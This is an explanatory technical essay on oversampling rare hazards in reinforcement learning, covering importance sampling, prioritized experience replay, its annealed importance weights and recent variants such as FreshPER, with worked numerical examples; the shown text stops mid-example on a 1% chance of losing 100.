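# Prioritized experience replay and regret-based level replay as ways of training agents on rare hazards

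## Why train on rare events more often than they happen?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. It learns most about the situations it meets most often. This is a problem for safety because the most damaging events tend to be rare, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over or a cable failure that cuts a city off the network. Several training methods therefore show the agent some experiences more often than they naturally occur. Prioritized experience replay (PER) repeats single moments that the agent predicted badly. PAIRED and prioritized level replay (PLR) select whole environments in which the agent did much worse than it could have done. PER corrects for its uneven sampling using importance sampling, an older statistical technique that deliberately draws rare cases too often and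 then adjusts the results to compensate.

### How an agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state (for example, its position, speed and surroundings), chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. These four items make up a transition. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so a reward three steps later is multiplied by γ³.

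The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The agent does not know V. It keeps an estimate and corrects it after each transition, in proportion to the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward is r and the next state is s′. Suppose the agent values its current state at 5, receives a reward of 1, and moves to a state it values at 3, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 3.7, so the TD error is −1.3, and the agent lowers its estimate for the current state by a fraction of 1.3. Q-learning, a widely used variant, keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and replaces V(s′) with the estimate for the best next action.

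Many agents store their past transitions in a replay buffer and train on small batches drawn from it at random. Some train in an environment that varies from one episode to the next. Each specific configuration, such as one maze or one road with ice patches in particular places, is called a level.

A hazard is a state or event that causes serious harm by the designer's measure, whatever the agent's prediction error. This includes a crash that the agent predicts perfectly but excludes a harmless flickering screen that it can never predict. The deployment frequency of an event is how often it occurs where people will use the agent, rather than in training.

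### One chance in a thousand

If a hazard occurs in 1 episode out of 1,000 and gives a return of −1,000, while every other episode returns 0, the true average return is −1. An experimenter who runs 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of never seeing the hazard and estimating the average as 0. There is another 37% chance of seeing it once and estimating the average correctly. In the remaining quarter of cases, the hazard occurs at least twice and the estimate is −2 or lower.

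Hazards are just as scarce in the replay buffer. If episodes last 100 steps and the buffer holds a million transitions, it covers 10,000 episodes and therefore about ten hazardous moments. An agent that samples batches of 32 uniformly draws one of these moments in roughly one batch out of 3,000. Resampling the buffer can raise that rate, but it cannot supply a hazard that the agent never encountered.

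More data improves the estimate of a rare event's probability, but slowly. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that estimating a probability μ to within a relative error e takes more than (1 − μ)/(μe²) samples. For a one-in-a-thousand event and a relative error of 10%, that is about 100,000 episodes. They add that failure probabilities in safety-critical settings may be as low as one in a billion, which would require about 100 billion episodes for the same relative error.

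### Importance sampling

Let x stand for an episode, f(x) for its return and p(x) for its true probability. Now draw episodes from some other distribution q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the average alone:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The left side is the average return in the real world. The right side is the average, over episodes drawn from q, of the return times the importance weight p(x)/q(x), which is the true probability divided by the sampling probability. The two sides are equal as long as q gives some chance to every episode that contributes to the real-world average. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments.

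Suppose an experimenter uses a simulator to raise the frequency of a hazard from 1 episode in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Each hazardous episode then gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and each ordinary one gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. Each hazard counts as −10 in the average instead of −1,000, but hazards occur a hundred times as often.

| | Hazard at its true rate | Hazard at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a hazardous episode | 1 | 0.01 |
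| Weight on an ordinary episode | 1 | 1.11 |
| Average weighted return | −1 | −1 |
| Variance per episode | 999 | 9 |
| Typical error after 1,000 episodes | about 1.0 | about 0.095 |

The variances come from a standard formula, the sum of p(x)²f(x)²/q(x) minus the square of the average. After 1,000 episodes at the true rate, the typical error is as large as the average itself. With oversampling, the error is about a tenth of the average, and matching that precision at the true rate would take 111 times as many episodes.

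The lecture chapter *Importance sampling* gives a more extreme example. A random walk starts at 0 and drifts left by an average of one unit per step, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it reaches +10 before −5. None of a million simulated walks did, so the plain estimate was zero. Simulating a million walks without the drift, then weighting the results to correct for its removal, gave an estimate of about 6.7 in ten billion, with roughly 5% uncertainty.

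### The best sampling distribution, and why nobody has it

The same chapter proves that the best q samples each episode in proportion to its probability times the size of its return, p(x)·|f(x)|. In the example above, ordinary episodes return 0, so the best sampler draws the hazard every time. Each draw then contributes −1,000 × 0.001 = −1, so the variance is zero and a single episode gives the exact answer.

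The ideal sampling distribution is proportional to p(x)·|f(x)|, but it can't be used directly. Normalizing p(x)·|f(x)| means dividing it by its total, and when all returns have the same sign, that total is the average being estimated, up to sign. The practical strategy is to look for a q that is roughly proportional to p(x)·|f(x)|.

Oversampling at the wrong rate can increase variance. If ordinary episodes return 100 instead of 0, the best rate for sampling the hazard falls to about 1 in 100. Sampling it at 1 in 10 gives a variance of about 1,318 per episode, against 1,209 without oversampling, because reweighting the ordinary returns adds more variance than the extra hazard samples remove. Sampling the hazard too rarely is worse. In the original example, drawing it at 1 in 100,000 gives a variance of 99,999. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable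 problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

The usual solution is to learn q while sampling, which is called adaptive importance sampling. Corso and colleagues use it to estimate how often an autonomous system fails. Their method runs a batch of simulated episodes, ranks them by how close they came to failure, and at first treats the worst fraction as failures. It then shifts the sampling distribution towards those episodes, using importance weights to account for how likely each one really is, and repeats with a stricter threshold until the worst fraction contains only real failures. Because experimenters often can't control a simulator's physics, the method changes only the disturbances, whose true distribution must be known. In one earlier driving study, these were a pedestrian's movements and noise in the car's sensors. Corso and colleagues also train several sampling distributions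 at once, because a single one may find one type of failure and miss others.

The 2021 paper *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* treats the same problem as value estimation. Its method expresses the probability of the rare event as an expected total reward and moves the simulator's transition probabilities towards the zero-variance distribution. Both methods produce an estimate without changing the system under test, so the system becomes safer only if someone acts on the result.

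### From estimating to training

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, brought the idea into the agent's own learning rule. They assume that from any state s the world usually moves on in the normal way, but with a small probability ε(s) a rare event takes over, whatever the agent does. Rarity alone does not qualify an event: its consequences must also make a large difference to the value function. The simulator has one dial, the probability of a rare event, which they turn up from ε to some higher ε̂. The weight is ε/ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise, and the error that drives learning becomes

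w · (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)

The algorithm sets the probability of sampling a rare event to match the ideal distribution as closely as a single parameter can. For each state, it keeps two running totals, one for the part of the state's value that comes through rare events and one for the part that comes through normal events. The probability starts at one half and then follows the rare events' share of the combined total, but the algorithm always leaves some chance of sampling each kind.

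Frank and colleagues first tested their method on random ten-state problems with an extra rare state at a probability of 0.001. Ordinary TD learning received 2,300 real steps for every step of the new method and still did worse. They then tested it on a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple fixed policy built the cheapest network that connected them all, so any broken link cut off at least one city. Each link failed about once in four years. They put the chance of some failure at about 0.9% a day (nine links at that rate work out nearer 0.6%), and their algorithm settled on simulating one at 15.5% a day. Its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly. The uncorrected estimate swung widely but reached the same figure on longer runs, so here oversampling made the estimate converge faster without changing the result. The method only evaluates a policy,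 so it can estimate the value of the fragile network but does not search for a better one. It also needs a list of the rare states and their true probability before it starts.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) needs no list of rare events and also trains the policy. It works with environment variables, which are features such as wind speed that are random in the real world but can be set in a simulator. The method alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy by following an estimate of the gradient of the average return, with an importance weight on each episode. The second adjusts the distribution of the environment variables to reduce the variance of that estimate. If rare wind conditions account for most of the variance, the sampler comes to draw them more often.

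One test of OFFER used mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. In 1 episode out of 100, the landscape shifted and every penalty grew a thousandfold. OFFER learned to sample the rare version about 80% of the time, which gives a rare episode a weight of about 0.0125 and an ordinary one a weight of about 4.95. The baseline, which sampled at the true rate, learned to drive in ordinary episodes, but its average return hardly changed because the rare episodes dominated it. OFFER was slower on ordinary episodes, but this was worthwhile because its average return at the true rate was higher. In a second version, the agent could not tell which landscape it was in, so it had to find one compromise policy. The best compromise depends on how common the rare landscape really is. OFFER again did much better than the baseline.

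OFFER needs a different kind of prior knowledge, because computing the weights requires the true probability of every transition it alters. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this requirement a drawback. The paper also argues that the environment distribution with the least noisy estimate need not be the one from which the policy learns fastest. That seems right to me in principle, but the mountain car results do not settle it, because the two distributions roughly coincided there.

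Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, carried Frank and colleagues' single dial over to Q-learning, where the policy changes as it learns. Their problem is edge computing, in which small servers near mobile users run jobs for them, and a job fails with its server unless the operator has paid to keep a backup elsewhere. The update keeps the earlier form:

w · (r + γ max Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)

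where the maximum runs over the next actions b. The weight multiplies only the reward and the next value. PER, by contrast, multiplies the whole TD error. The two agree on average, because the weights themselves average 1. In the running example, with the estimate at its true value of −1, the FIRE form gives an error of −9 after a hazard and +1 otherwise, and weighting the whole error gives −9.99 and +1.11. With the hazard at 1 in 10, both average zero, so neither moves an estimate that is already right.

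Siew and colleagues prove that their tabular algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rate, and they report lower costs when servers fail. They also argue that ordinary Q-learning cannot converge to the best policy at natural failure rates, since it may conclude that backups are not worth their storage cost. That is too strong as a general claim, because tabular Q-learning also converges if it visits every state and action often enough, but real training stops long before then. Their method, like that of Frank and colleagues, requires knowing in advance which states count as failures and how probable they are.

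### What to oversample, how to weight it, and what comes out

An agent that learns from a replay buffer or a stream of generated levels often has neither a list of hazards nor their probabilities. PER, PAIRED and PLR need neither, because they score experience by the agent's own performance. This makes them far easier to apply, but the experience they oversample is not necessarily dangerous.

A designer can oversample known failures, whatever makes the learning signal noisy, transitions with a large TD error, or levels with high regret (the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return there). The designer separately chooses how to weight the extra samples, and the weights can undo the oversampling fully, partly or not at all.

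Both decisions affect what the agent ends up being good at. With full weights, the target is still the average return at deployment frequency, and oversampling only changes how quickly and steadily the agent learns. Ciosek and Whiteson explicitly aim for this risk-neutral average, and Siew and colleagues use a separate algorithm for users who are more averse to failure. Without weights, oversampling changes the target. Suppose a precaution lowers the return by 5 per episode and removes the one-in-a-thousand hazard entirely. At the true rate, the hazard lowers the return by 1 per episode on average, so the agent does better to skip the precaution. If it trains with the hazard at 1 in 10 and no weights, the hazard appears to lower the return by 100 per episode, so the agent learns to take the precaution. A designer may well prefer the cautious agent, but the sampling rate then determines how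 much return the agent will give up to avoid the hazard, and nobody may have chosen that rate with this in mind.

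## How does prioritized experience replay choose what to replay?

PER gives every transition in the replay buffer a priority based on the size of its last known TD error, and replays high-priority transitions more often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) added it to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values for Atari games from screen images. DQN's buffer holds the latest million transitions. The agent trains on a batch of 32 after every four new transitions, so it replays each one eight times on average before the buffer discards it. With uniform sampling, a new transition waits about 125,000 steps on average for its first replay, however surprising it was.

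Ideally, the priority would measure how much the agent can still learn from a transition. An agent cannot measure this directly, so Schaul and colleagues use the TD error as a proxy. Q-learning already computes this error for every update, so using it adds almost no computation.

### The ancestor: prioritized sweeping

The idea goes back to *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993). Its agent keeps a model of its environment, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state and what reward follows. It can use this model to recompute the value of a state without visiting it. Recomputing every state after every step would be slow, though, and most values would hardly change.

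Moore and Atkeson's agent therefore keeps a queue. Van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, set out the cycle. The agent takes the top state s off the queue, recomputes its value and notes the change, ΔV(s). It then looks up every earlier state s̄ and action ā that can lead to s, and computes a priority for each:

p = P(s | s̄, ā) · |ΔV(s)|

where P(s | s̄, ā) is the probability that the action leads to s. The earlier state joins the queue with this priority, or moves up if it was already there with a lower one.

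Suppose the agent learns that a state it valued at 0 is worth −1,000. A state with an action that leads there half the time gets a priority of 500, while a state with an action that leads there once in a thousand times gets a priority of 1. Value updates therefore spread backwards from the hazard, fastest along the most likely routes.

PER applies the same principle without a model. It keeps the size of the error but drops the transition probability and the step that promotes earlier states. The buffer partly makes up for the missing probability, because common transitions fill more of it. Dropping the promotion step causes problems when priorities go out of date.

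### The algorithm step by step

The TD error of a newly stored transition has not been computed yet. PER gives the transition the highest priority seen so far, so that the agent soon replays it at least once.

Schaul and colleagues tried the simplest next step, always replaying the transition with the largest error, and found several problems. If a transition has a small error on its first replay, the buffer may discard it before the agent replays it again. Random rewards can keep an error large even when there is nothing left to learn. Errors also shrink slowly in a neural network, so the agent keeps replaying the same few transitions and overfits to them.

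PER instead draws transitions at random, with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where p_i is the priority of transition i and the sum runs over the whole buffer. The priority exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours high priorities. At 0, sampling is uniform. There are two versions of the priority:

- The proportional version uses p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where δ_i is the TD error and ε is a small constant that keeps a transition with zero error from disappearing altogether.
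- The rank-based version sorts the buffer by error size and uses p_i = 1/rank(i), so the largest error gets 1, the second largest 1/2, and so on.

In the proportional version, a group of similar transitions gets a share of the draws roughly proportional to the number of transitions in the group times |δ|^α, where δ is their TD error. At α = 1, this is frequency times the size of the TD error, which has the same form as the ideal importance sampling distribution but with the TD error in place of the return.

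Computing a million probabilities for every draw would be too slow, so the proportional version uses a sum-tree. The bottom of the tree holds one number per transition, its priority raised to the power α. Each node above holds the sum of the two nodes beneath it, and the top node holds the total. If four transitions have the numbers 1, 4, 2 and 3, the two nodes above them each hold 5 and the top holds 10. To draw a transition, the agent picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 6.2. This is more than the 5 on the left, so the agent subtracts 5 and goes right with 1.2. The first number there is 2, which is more than 1.2, so the agent picks the third transition. With a million transitions, drawing one or updating its priority takes about 20 such steps. For a batch of 32, the agent divides the total into 32 equal ranges and draws once from each, which spreads the batch across the buffer.

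The rank-based version keeps the transitions in a partly sorted list and sorts it fully only once every million steps. It divides the list into 32 segments of equal probability and draws one transition from each. Schaul and colleagues measured a 2% to 4% increase in running time.

The agent then computes the current TD error of each transition in the batch and stores its absolute value as the new priority. It does not change the other priorities. It then updates the network, scaling each error by an importance weight. The strength of this weighting depends on the correction exponent β, which is covered in the next section.

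### Ten hazards among 10,000 transitions

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 transitions. Ten are hazards with a TD error of 10, and the other 9,990 have an error of 0.1. With α = 0.6, each hazard has a weight of 10^0.6 = 3.98 and each ordinary transition has a weight of 0.1^0.6 = 0.25. The hazards' weights add up to 39.8 out of a total of 2,549, so hazards make up about 1.6% of the draws.

| Sampling rule | Hazards' share of draws | Average hazards per batch of 32 |
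|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Proportional, α = 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| Proportional, α = 1 | 9.1% | 2.9 |
| Proportional, α = 0.6, errors capped at 1 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| Rank-based, α = 0.7 | 7.9% | 2.5 |

Schaul and colleagues chose the values 0.6 and 0.7 for the two versions. Under the proportional version, the agent sees a hazard about once every two batches instead of once every 31. The gain is slightly smaller in a running agent because new transitions also enter at the highest priority. With four new transitions for every batch of 32, first replays take about an eighth of the draws, and the hazards' share falls to about 1.4%.

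The Atari agents used a cap like the one in the fourth row. DQN clips rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1 for stability, which in this example would remove about 80% of the extra replay that hazards receive. Clipping also gives a catastrophe worth −1,000 the same reward as a setback worth −1. The rank-based version ignores the size of the error, so it would give the ten hazards 7.9% of the draws even if their error were only 0.2.

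As the agent learns to predict the hazards, their share of the draws falls. Under the proportional version, it is 1.0% at an error of 5 and back to 0.1% at an error of 0.1. PER gives no extra replay to a crash that the agent predicts correctly, even if the agent keeps crashing.

### What the original experiments tested

Schaul and colleagues began with the Blind Cliffwalk, an environment they designed to make useful experience scarce. The agent moves through a row of states, and in each it must choose the right one of two actions. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and the right action in the last state earns a reward of 1. The right action alternates from state to state, so the agent cannot work out a general rule. With 16 states, random play succeeds on average once in 65,536 episodes.

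"Prioritized Experience Replay" compares sampling rules by how many updates each needs to learn the correct values. The replay buffer contained every possible sequence of actions. For 16 states, this gave 131,070 transitions, only one of which carried the reward. The benchmark was an oracle that always picked the transition whose replay would most reduce the overall error. Its advantage over uniform sampling grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Prioritizing by TD error recovered much of that advantage, and the numbers of updates differed by several orders of magnitude.

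This clearly shows how replay can find one important memory among many useless ones. The conditions were favourable because the success was already in the buffer and nothing in the environment was random, so the agent could learn from every large error. The result also depended on the initial value estimates. If they all start at zero, unrewarded transitions have no error at first, so the greedy version puts them at the bottom of its queue.

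The main test used 57 Atari games and Double DQN, a version of DQN that picks the best next action with one copy of the network and estimates its value with another. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The proportional version raised the median score from 111% to 128% and beat the baseline on 42 games. The rank-based version reached 113% and beat the baseline on 38. The proportional version also raised the mean from 418% to 551%, but Schaul and colleagues caution that one game, Video Pinball, dominates the mean. The proportional version reached Double DQN's final median score after 38% of the training time.

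In 2015 this was the best published result on the benchmark. Each score came from a single training run per game, so small differences on individual games are unreliable, although the improvement across so many games is harder to put down to chance. The score is an average of game points, so the test measures how efficiently the agent learns to play, not whether it handles rare and costly events any better.

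The experiment closest to the problem of rare hazards used supervised learning. Schaul and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset after removing 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4. The test images kept all ten digits in their normal proportions. The first network trained on uniformly drawn images, with no information about which digits were rare. The second used that information by giving errors on the rare digits a weight of 100. The third did not have it, but drew images in proportion to its last error on each one, with α = 1 and no importance weights. The third network did better than the first and came close to the second. This supports the idea that errors can point to rare cases that nobody has labelled as rare.

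Several features of the test limit what it can show about dangerous cases. The rare digits were in the training data from the start, and a network can learn to recognize them from clear examples. Misreading a 3 is penalized no more than misreading an 8, so the rare class differs only in its rarity. The test set also favors a network that treats the rare digits as common. A network tested at the training frequencies, with about one rare digit in a hundred, would gain much less from the extra attention to rare digits and might lose accuracy overall.

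Schaul and colleagues also chose each network's learning rate by its performance on balanced validation images, so even the networks without the hint got some indirect help from data in which the rare digits were common. An engineer looking for unknown hazards would rarely have such a validation set. The curves show the median of three runs, and Schaul and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

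### Priorities that go out of date

Each update changes the network, which changes the true TD errors of transitions throughout the buffer. PER corrects a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so most stored priorities are out of date.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, show that drawing examples in proportion to their error and training on the squared error gives the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, as drawing uniformly and training on the cube of the error. The cube puts more emphasis on large errors, which can speed up early learning. The equivalence holds only if all the priorities are current, so outdated priorities weaken the method.

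One test used a small regression problem, in which a network learned a curve that oscillates quickly on one side and slowly on the other. Refreshing every priority after every batch worked much better than refreshing only the priorities of the transitions in the batch, as PER does. The same was true in mountain car with a deliberately tiny network, where every update disturbs the values of many other states. A full refresh is not practical at scale because, with DQN's settings, it would mean evaluating a million transitions for each batch of 32.

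Stale priorities do the most harm when the true error has grown. The agent soon replays and corrects a transition whose stored error is too high, but it may go a long time without replaying one whose stored error is too low. In the 10,000-transition example, suppose the agent learns that a certain state leads to a crash whatever it does next. The transition into that state now has a large true error, but its stored error is still 0.1, so the agent will take about 317 batches on average to draw it, compared with 313 under uniform sampling. It draws each crash about once every 20 batches.

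This is a problem for safety because the agent usually has to act well before a crash to avoid it, so what it learns from the crash has to reach those earlier states. Prioritized sweeping raises the priority of the earlier states immediately. Schaul and colleagues describe one variant of PER that adds a transition's error to the priority of the one before it, and another that raises the priority of transitions the agent has not replayed for a while, but they use neither in their main experiments.

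Pan and colleagues return to using a model of the environment, which their method searches for states with large current errors and then uses to generate imagined transitions from those states. PER is also limited because its buffer covers only states the agent has visited, and the imagined transitions help with this. The method requires a learned or given model, and an inaccurate one could be least reliable in the rare states that matter most.

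### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

PER is still a standard part of agents that learn Q-values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as one of the two most important parts of Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combined six improvements to DQN. Removing either prioritized replay or multi-step returns, which use several future rewards in each update, sharply reduced Rainbow's performance on Atari. Bista also argues that PER can prioritize rare events in drone networks, such as sudden congestion or a drained battery, but warns that a large TD error may come from noise or corrupted data.

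Much of the recent work adds a measure of age to the priority. *GB-DQN* (2025), a method for environments that change during training, uses a weighted average of a TD-error term and a recency term, and still gives new transitions the highest priority. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) favours transitions that are both recent and surprising. If two transitions have the same error, the older one is always less likely to be selected. These changes reduce the harm from old experience, but they make an agent forget a hazard that it met once, long ago.

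Replay is less common in training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this training as almost entirely on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own latest outputs and then discards them. The survey notes that new outputs are relatively easy to generate, since they need only a pass through the model. This is less true when the model has to search the web or use tools. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search task that needs over 5,000 document retrievals per training step.

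Their method, FreshPER, stores whole trajectories, each a complete attempt at a task. It multiplies the usual priority by a factor that shrinks with age:

p_i = (|r_i| + ε) · exp(−Δ_i/τ)

where r_i is the reward for the trajectory, Δ_i is its age in training steps and τ sets the speed of the decay. At the default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps. The training algorithm has no value function and therefore no TD error, so the size of the reward takes its place. The argument for an exponential is that old trajectories become less informative as the model moves away from the version that produced them. Ma and colleagues prove an exponential limit in terms of how far the two versions have diverged, then assume that this divergence grows steadily with age.

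They compared FreshPER with training without replay and with the same priority without the age factor, which they call standard PER. These are the best scores that each method reached:

| Task | No replay | Without age decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
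| Sokoban puzzle, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

FreshPER came first on all seven tasks, but two of the gains are tiny and the evidence for the large ones is weak. All runs shared one random seed, the scores are peaks rather than final results, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. The version without age decay also used importance weights, which the default FreshPER did not, so age decay is not the only difference between them. Training on the image version of FrozenLake lasted 100 steps. If age is measured in the same steps, a τ of 500 lowers the oldest trajectory's priority by only 18%, which seems too little to explain a rise from 0.250 to 0.630.

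The comparison also provides little evidence about PER as Schaul and colleagues designed it, because their method updates a priority at every replay, while a reward-based priority stays fixed once stored.

Other methods differ more from the original. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) prioritizes whole problems, which the model attempts again, avoiding stale outputs. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store single answers and rank them by how far each answer's reward was from the model's expected reward. They delete answers above a fixed age and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks than training without replay. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) assesses a stored answer's value separately from its fit with the current model.

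The choice of priority affects how often hazards are replayed. Ma and colleagues use the absolute value of the reward so that large penalties, like large rewards, lead to more replay, but this helps with hazards only if the task penalizes them. In FrozenLake, the model must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A trajectory that ends in a hole therefore has a priority close to zero, and FreshPER will replay it far less often than a safe crossing.

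## What does the annealed importance weight correct?

PER draws some transitions far more often than uniform sampling would, so their outcomes pull harder on the network's estimates. To counter this, PER multiplies the TD error of each transition it draws by an importance weight:

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer. Uniform sampling would draw each one with probability 1/N, so the quantity in brackets is the uniform probability divided by the actual one, P(i). The exponent β sets how strongly the weights correct for oversampling, from no correction at β = 0, where every weight is 1, to full correction at β = 1.

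In the earlier example, the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, of which ten hazards have a TD error of 10 and the rest have an error of 0.1. With α = 0.6, PER draws each hazard about 15.6 times as often as uniform sampling would. A hazard's weight is 0.33 at β = 0.4 and 1/15.6, or 0.064, at β = 1. The net emphasis on a hazard is 15.6 times its weight, which is about 5.2 at β = 0.4 and exactly 1 at β = 1.

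### The schedule and the reasons for it

Schaul and colleagues raise β in a straight line during training, so that it reaches 1 only at the end. After a coarse search on eight games, they chose a starting value of 0.4 for the proportional version and 0.5 for the rank-based version. For the ten hazards, the proportional schedule works out as follows, assuming that their errors stay the same:

| Point in training | β | Weight on a hazard | Net emphasis on a hazard |
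|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1 | 15.6 |
| Start | 0.4 | 0.33 | 5.2 |
| Halfway | 0.7 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| End | 1 | 0.064 | 1 |

Schaul and colleagues give two reasons for delaying the full correction. Oversampling changes the values the estimates converge to, even if the policy never changes, so the correction has to be complete by the time the estimates converge. They also hypothesize that a small bias does little harm earlier in training, when the policy, the states it visits and the learning targets are all changing anyway.

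PER also divides every weight by the largest weight, so that the weights can only shrink updates and a rarely drawn transition can't cause a huge one. In the example this changes almost nothing, because the largest weight, which belongs to the ordinary transitions, is only about 1.01. But if the buffer also holds one transition that the agent predicts almost perfectly, with an error of 0.0001, that transition's weight at β = 1 is 63 times that of an ordinary transition. Dividing by it makes every ordinary update 63 times smaller. At β = 0.4, the factor is 5.2. Schaul and colleagues point out that raising β therefore acts somewhat like lowering the learning rate.

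*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) describes one widely used implementation that divides the importance weights by the largest weight in the whole buffer, and another that, like the paper's own, divides by the largest in the current batch. Using the batch maximum prevents a single well-predicted transition elsewhere in the buffer from shrinking every update. But it scales each batch by a different amount, so even at β = 1 the average update only approximately matches uniform sampling.

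### The same target with steadier steps

With full correction and the same divisor throughout, PER's updates exactly match those of uniform sampling in expectation. PER draws transition i with probability P(i) and multiplies its error by 1/(N · P(i)), so on average the transition contributes its error divided by N, as it would under uniform sampling. The objective is unchanged, so full correction gives the agent no more incentive to avoid a hazard than uniform sampling does.

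The weight removes a bias that oversampling causes in two situations. One is when the same action in the same state sometimes ends well and sometimes badly, because PER then draws the surprising outcome too often. Rare hazards are often of this kind, such as a road that is icy one morning in a hundred. The other is when a network is too small to fit every transition and has to accept errors somewhere. If each action in a given state always has the same outcome, a table of values has no such bias, because it can reduce every error to zero however often each transition is drawn.

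At β = 1, PER still reduces the variance of the updates. Suppose the update from one draw is a single number, the weighted error, and all the errors in the example have the same sign. Under uniform sampling, the update has a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.098. With α = 0.6 and full correction, the mean is the same but the variance is 0.0045, about 22 times smaller. With α = 1, the variance is zero because every draw produces an update of the same size. Sampling with α = 1 is the ideal distribution from importance sampling, applied to the update instead of the return.

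For each full-sized step that an agent with uniform sampling takes on a hazard, the PER agent takes about 16 steps, each about a sixteenth as large. Schaul and colleagues argue that this suits neural networks, because the gradient is reliable only near the network's current parameters and one big step can overshoot. With several small steps, the agent can recompute the gradient along the way.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* tests full correction on a selection of Atari games, using the rank-based version with β fixed at 1, and compares it with uniform sampling and with prioritization at β = 0. The corrected agent learned more slowly at first than the uncorrected one, but was less likely to settle too early on a poor policy and sometimes finished with a better score. It also did better on average than uniform sampling, so PER keeps at least part of its advantage on Atari when it has the same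 objective as uniform sampling.

The comparison between β = 0 and β = 1 is less clean, because the uncorrected agent also used a learning rate four times smaller. Schaul and colleagues also describe their environments as nearly deterministic. The same move rarely has different outcomes, so oversampling could do little to distort the estimates. Results from these environments therefore cannot show how much the correction matters for hazards that occur by chance.

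### Oversampling is a change of loss function

Fujimoto and colleagues worked out what PER optimizes when the correction is incomplete. A loss function turns each TD error into a penalty, and training follows its gradient. Suppose the loss is |δ|^τ divided by τ, where τ = 2 gives the squared loss and τ = 1 gives the absolute error, or L1 loss. Their theorem states that PER with this loss has the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, as uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

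|δ|^(τ + α − αβ)

The proof only requires adding exponents. The gradient of the original loss has size |δ|^(τ−1). Prioritized sampling multiplies a transition's contribution by |δ|^α, and the importance weight multiplies it by |δ|^(−αβ). The product is |δ|^(τ − 1 + α − αβ), which is the gradient of a loss with the exponent above. The other factors, including the division by the largest weight, are the same for all transitions and affect only the overall scale.

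The exponent is 3 when τ = 2, α = 1 and β = 0, which gives the cubic loss that Pan and colleagues found. It is 2.36 with the same τ and the usual starting values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. At β = 1 the α terms cancel and the exponent is τ.

The theorem covers only the average gradient, and it assumes that every stored priority matches the current error, that the small constant ε is zero and that the largest weight comes from the whole buffer. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove which combination of priority and loss has the least variance for a given average gradient. It draws transitions in proportion to the size of the original gradient and then trains with the L1 loss, so every step has the same size. Prioritization can therefore reduce noise even though a different loss could reproduce its average effect.

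"An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay" calls the PER objective biased unless the exponent on the TD error is 2, because minimizing a squared loss gives the mean of the possible outcomes. Minimizing the L1 loss gives the median, and an exponent above 2 gives an estimate that leans towards extreme outcomes.

### A 1% chance of losing 100

Suppose an action ends the episode with an outcome of −100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its true mean is −1. Let the agent's estimate be −m. Harmless outcomes push the estimate up and the bad one pushes it down, each with a strength equal to the outcome's frequency times the size of the loss gradient. The estimate settles where the two balance.

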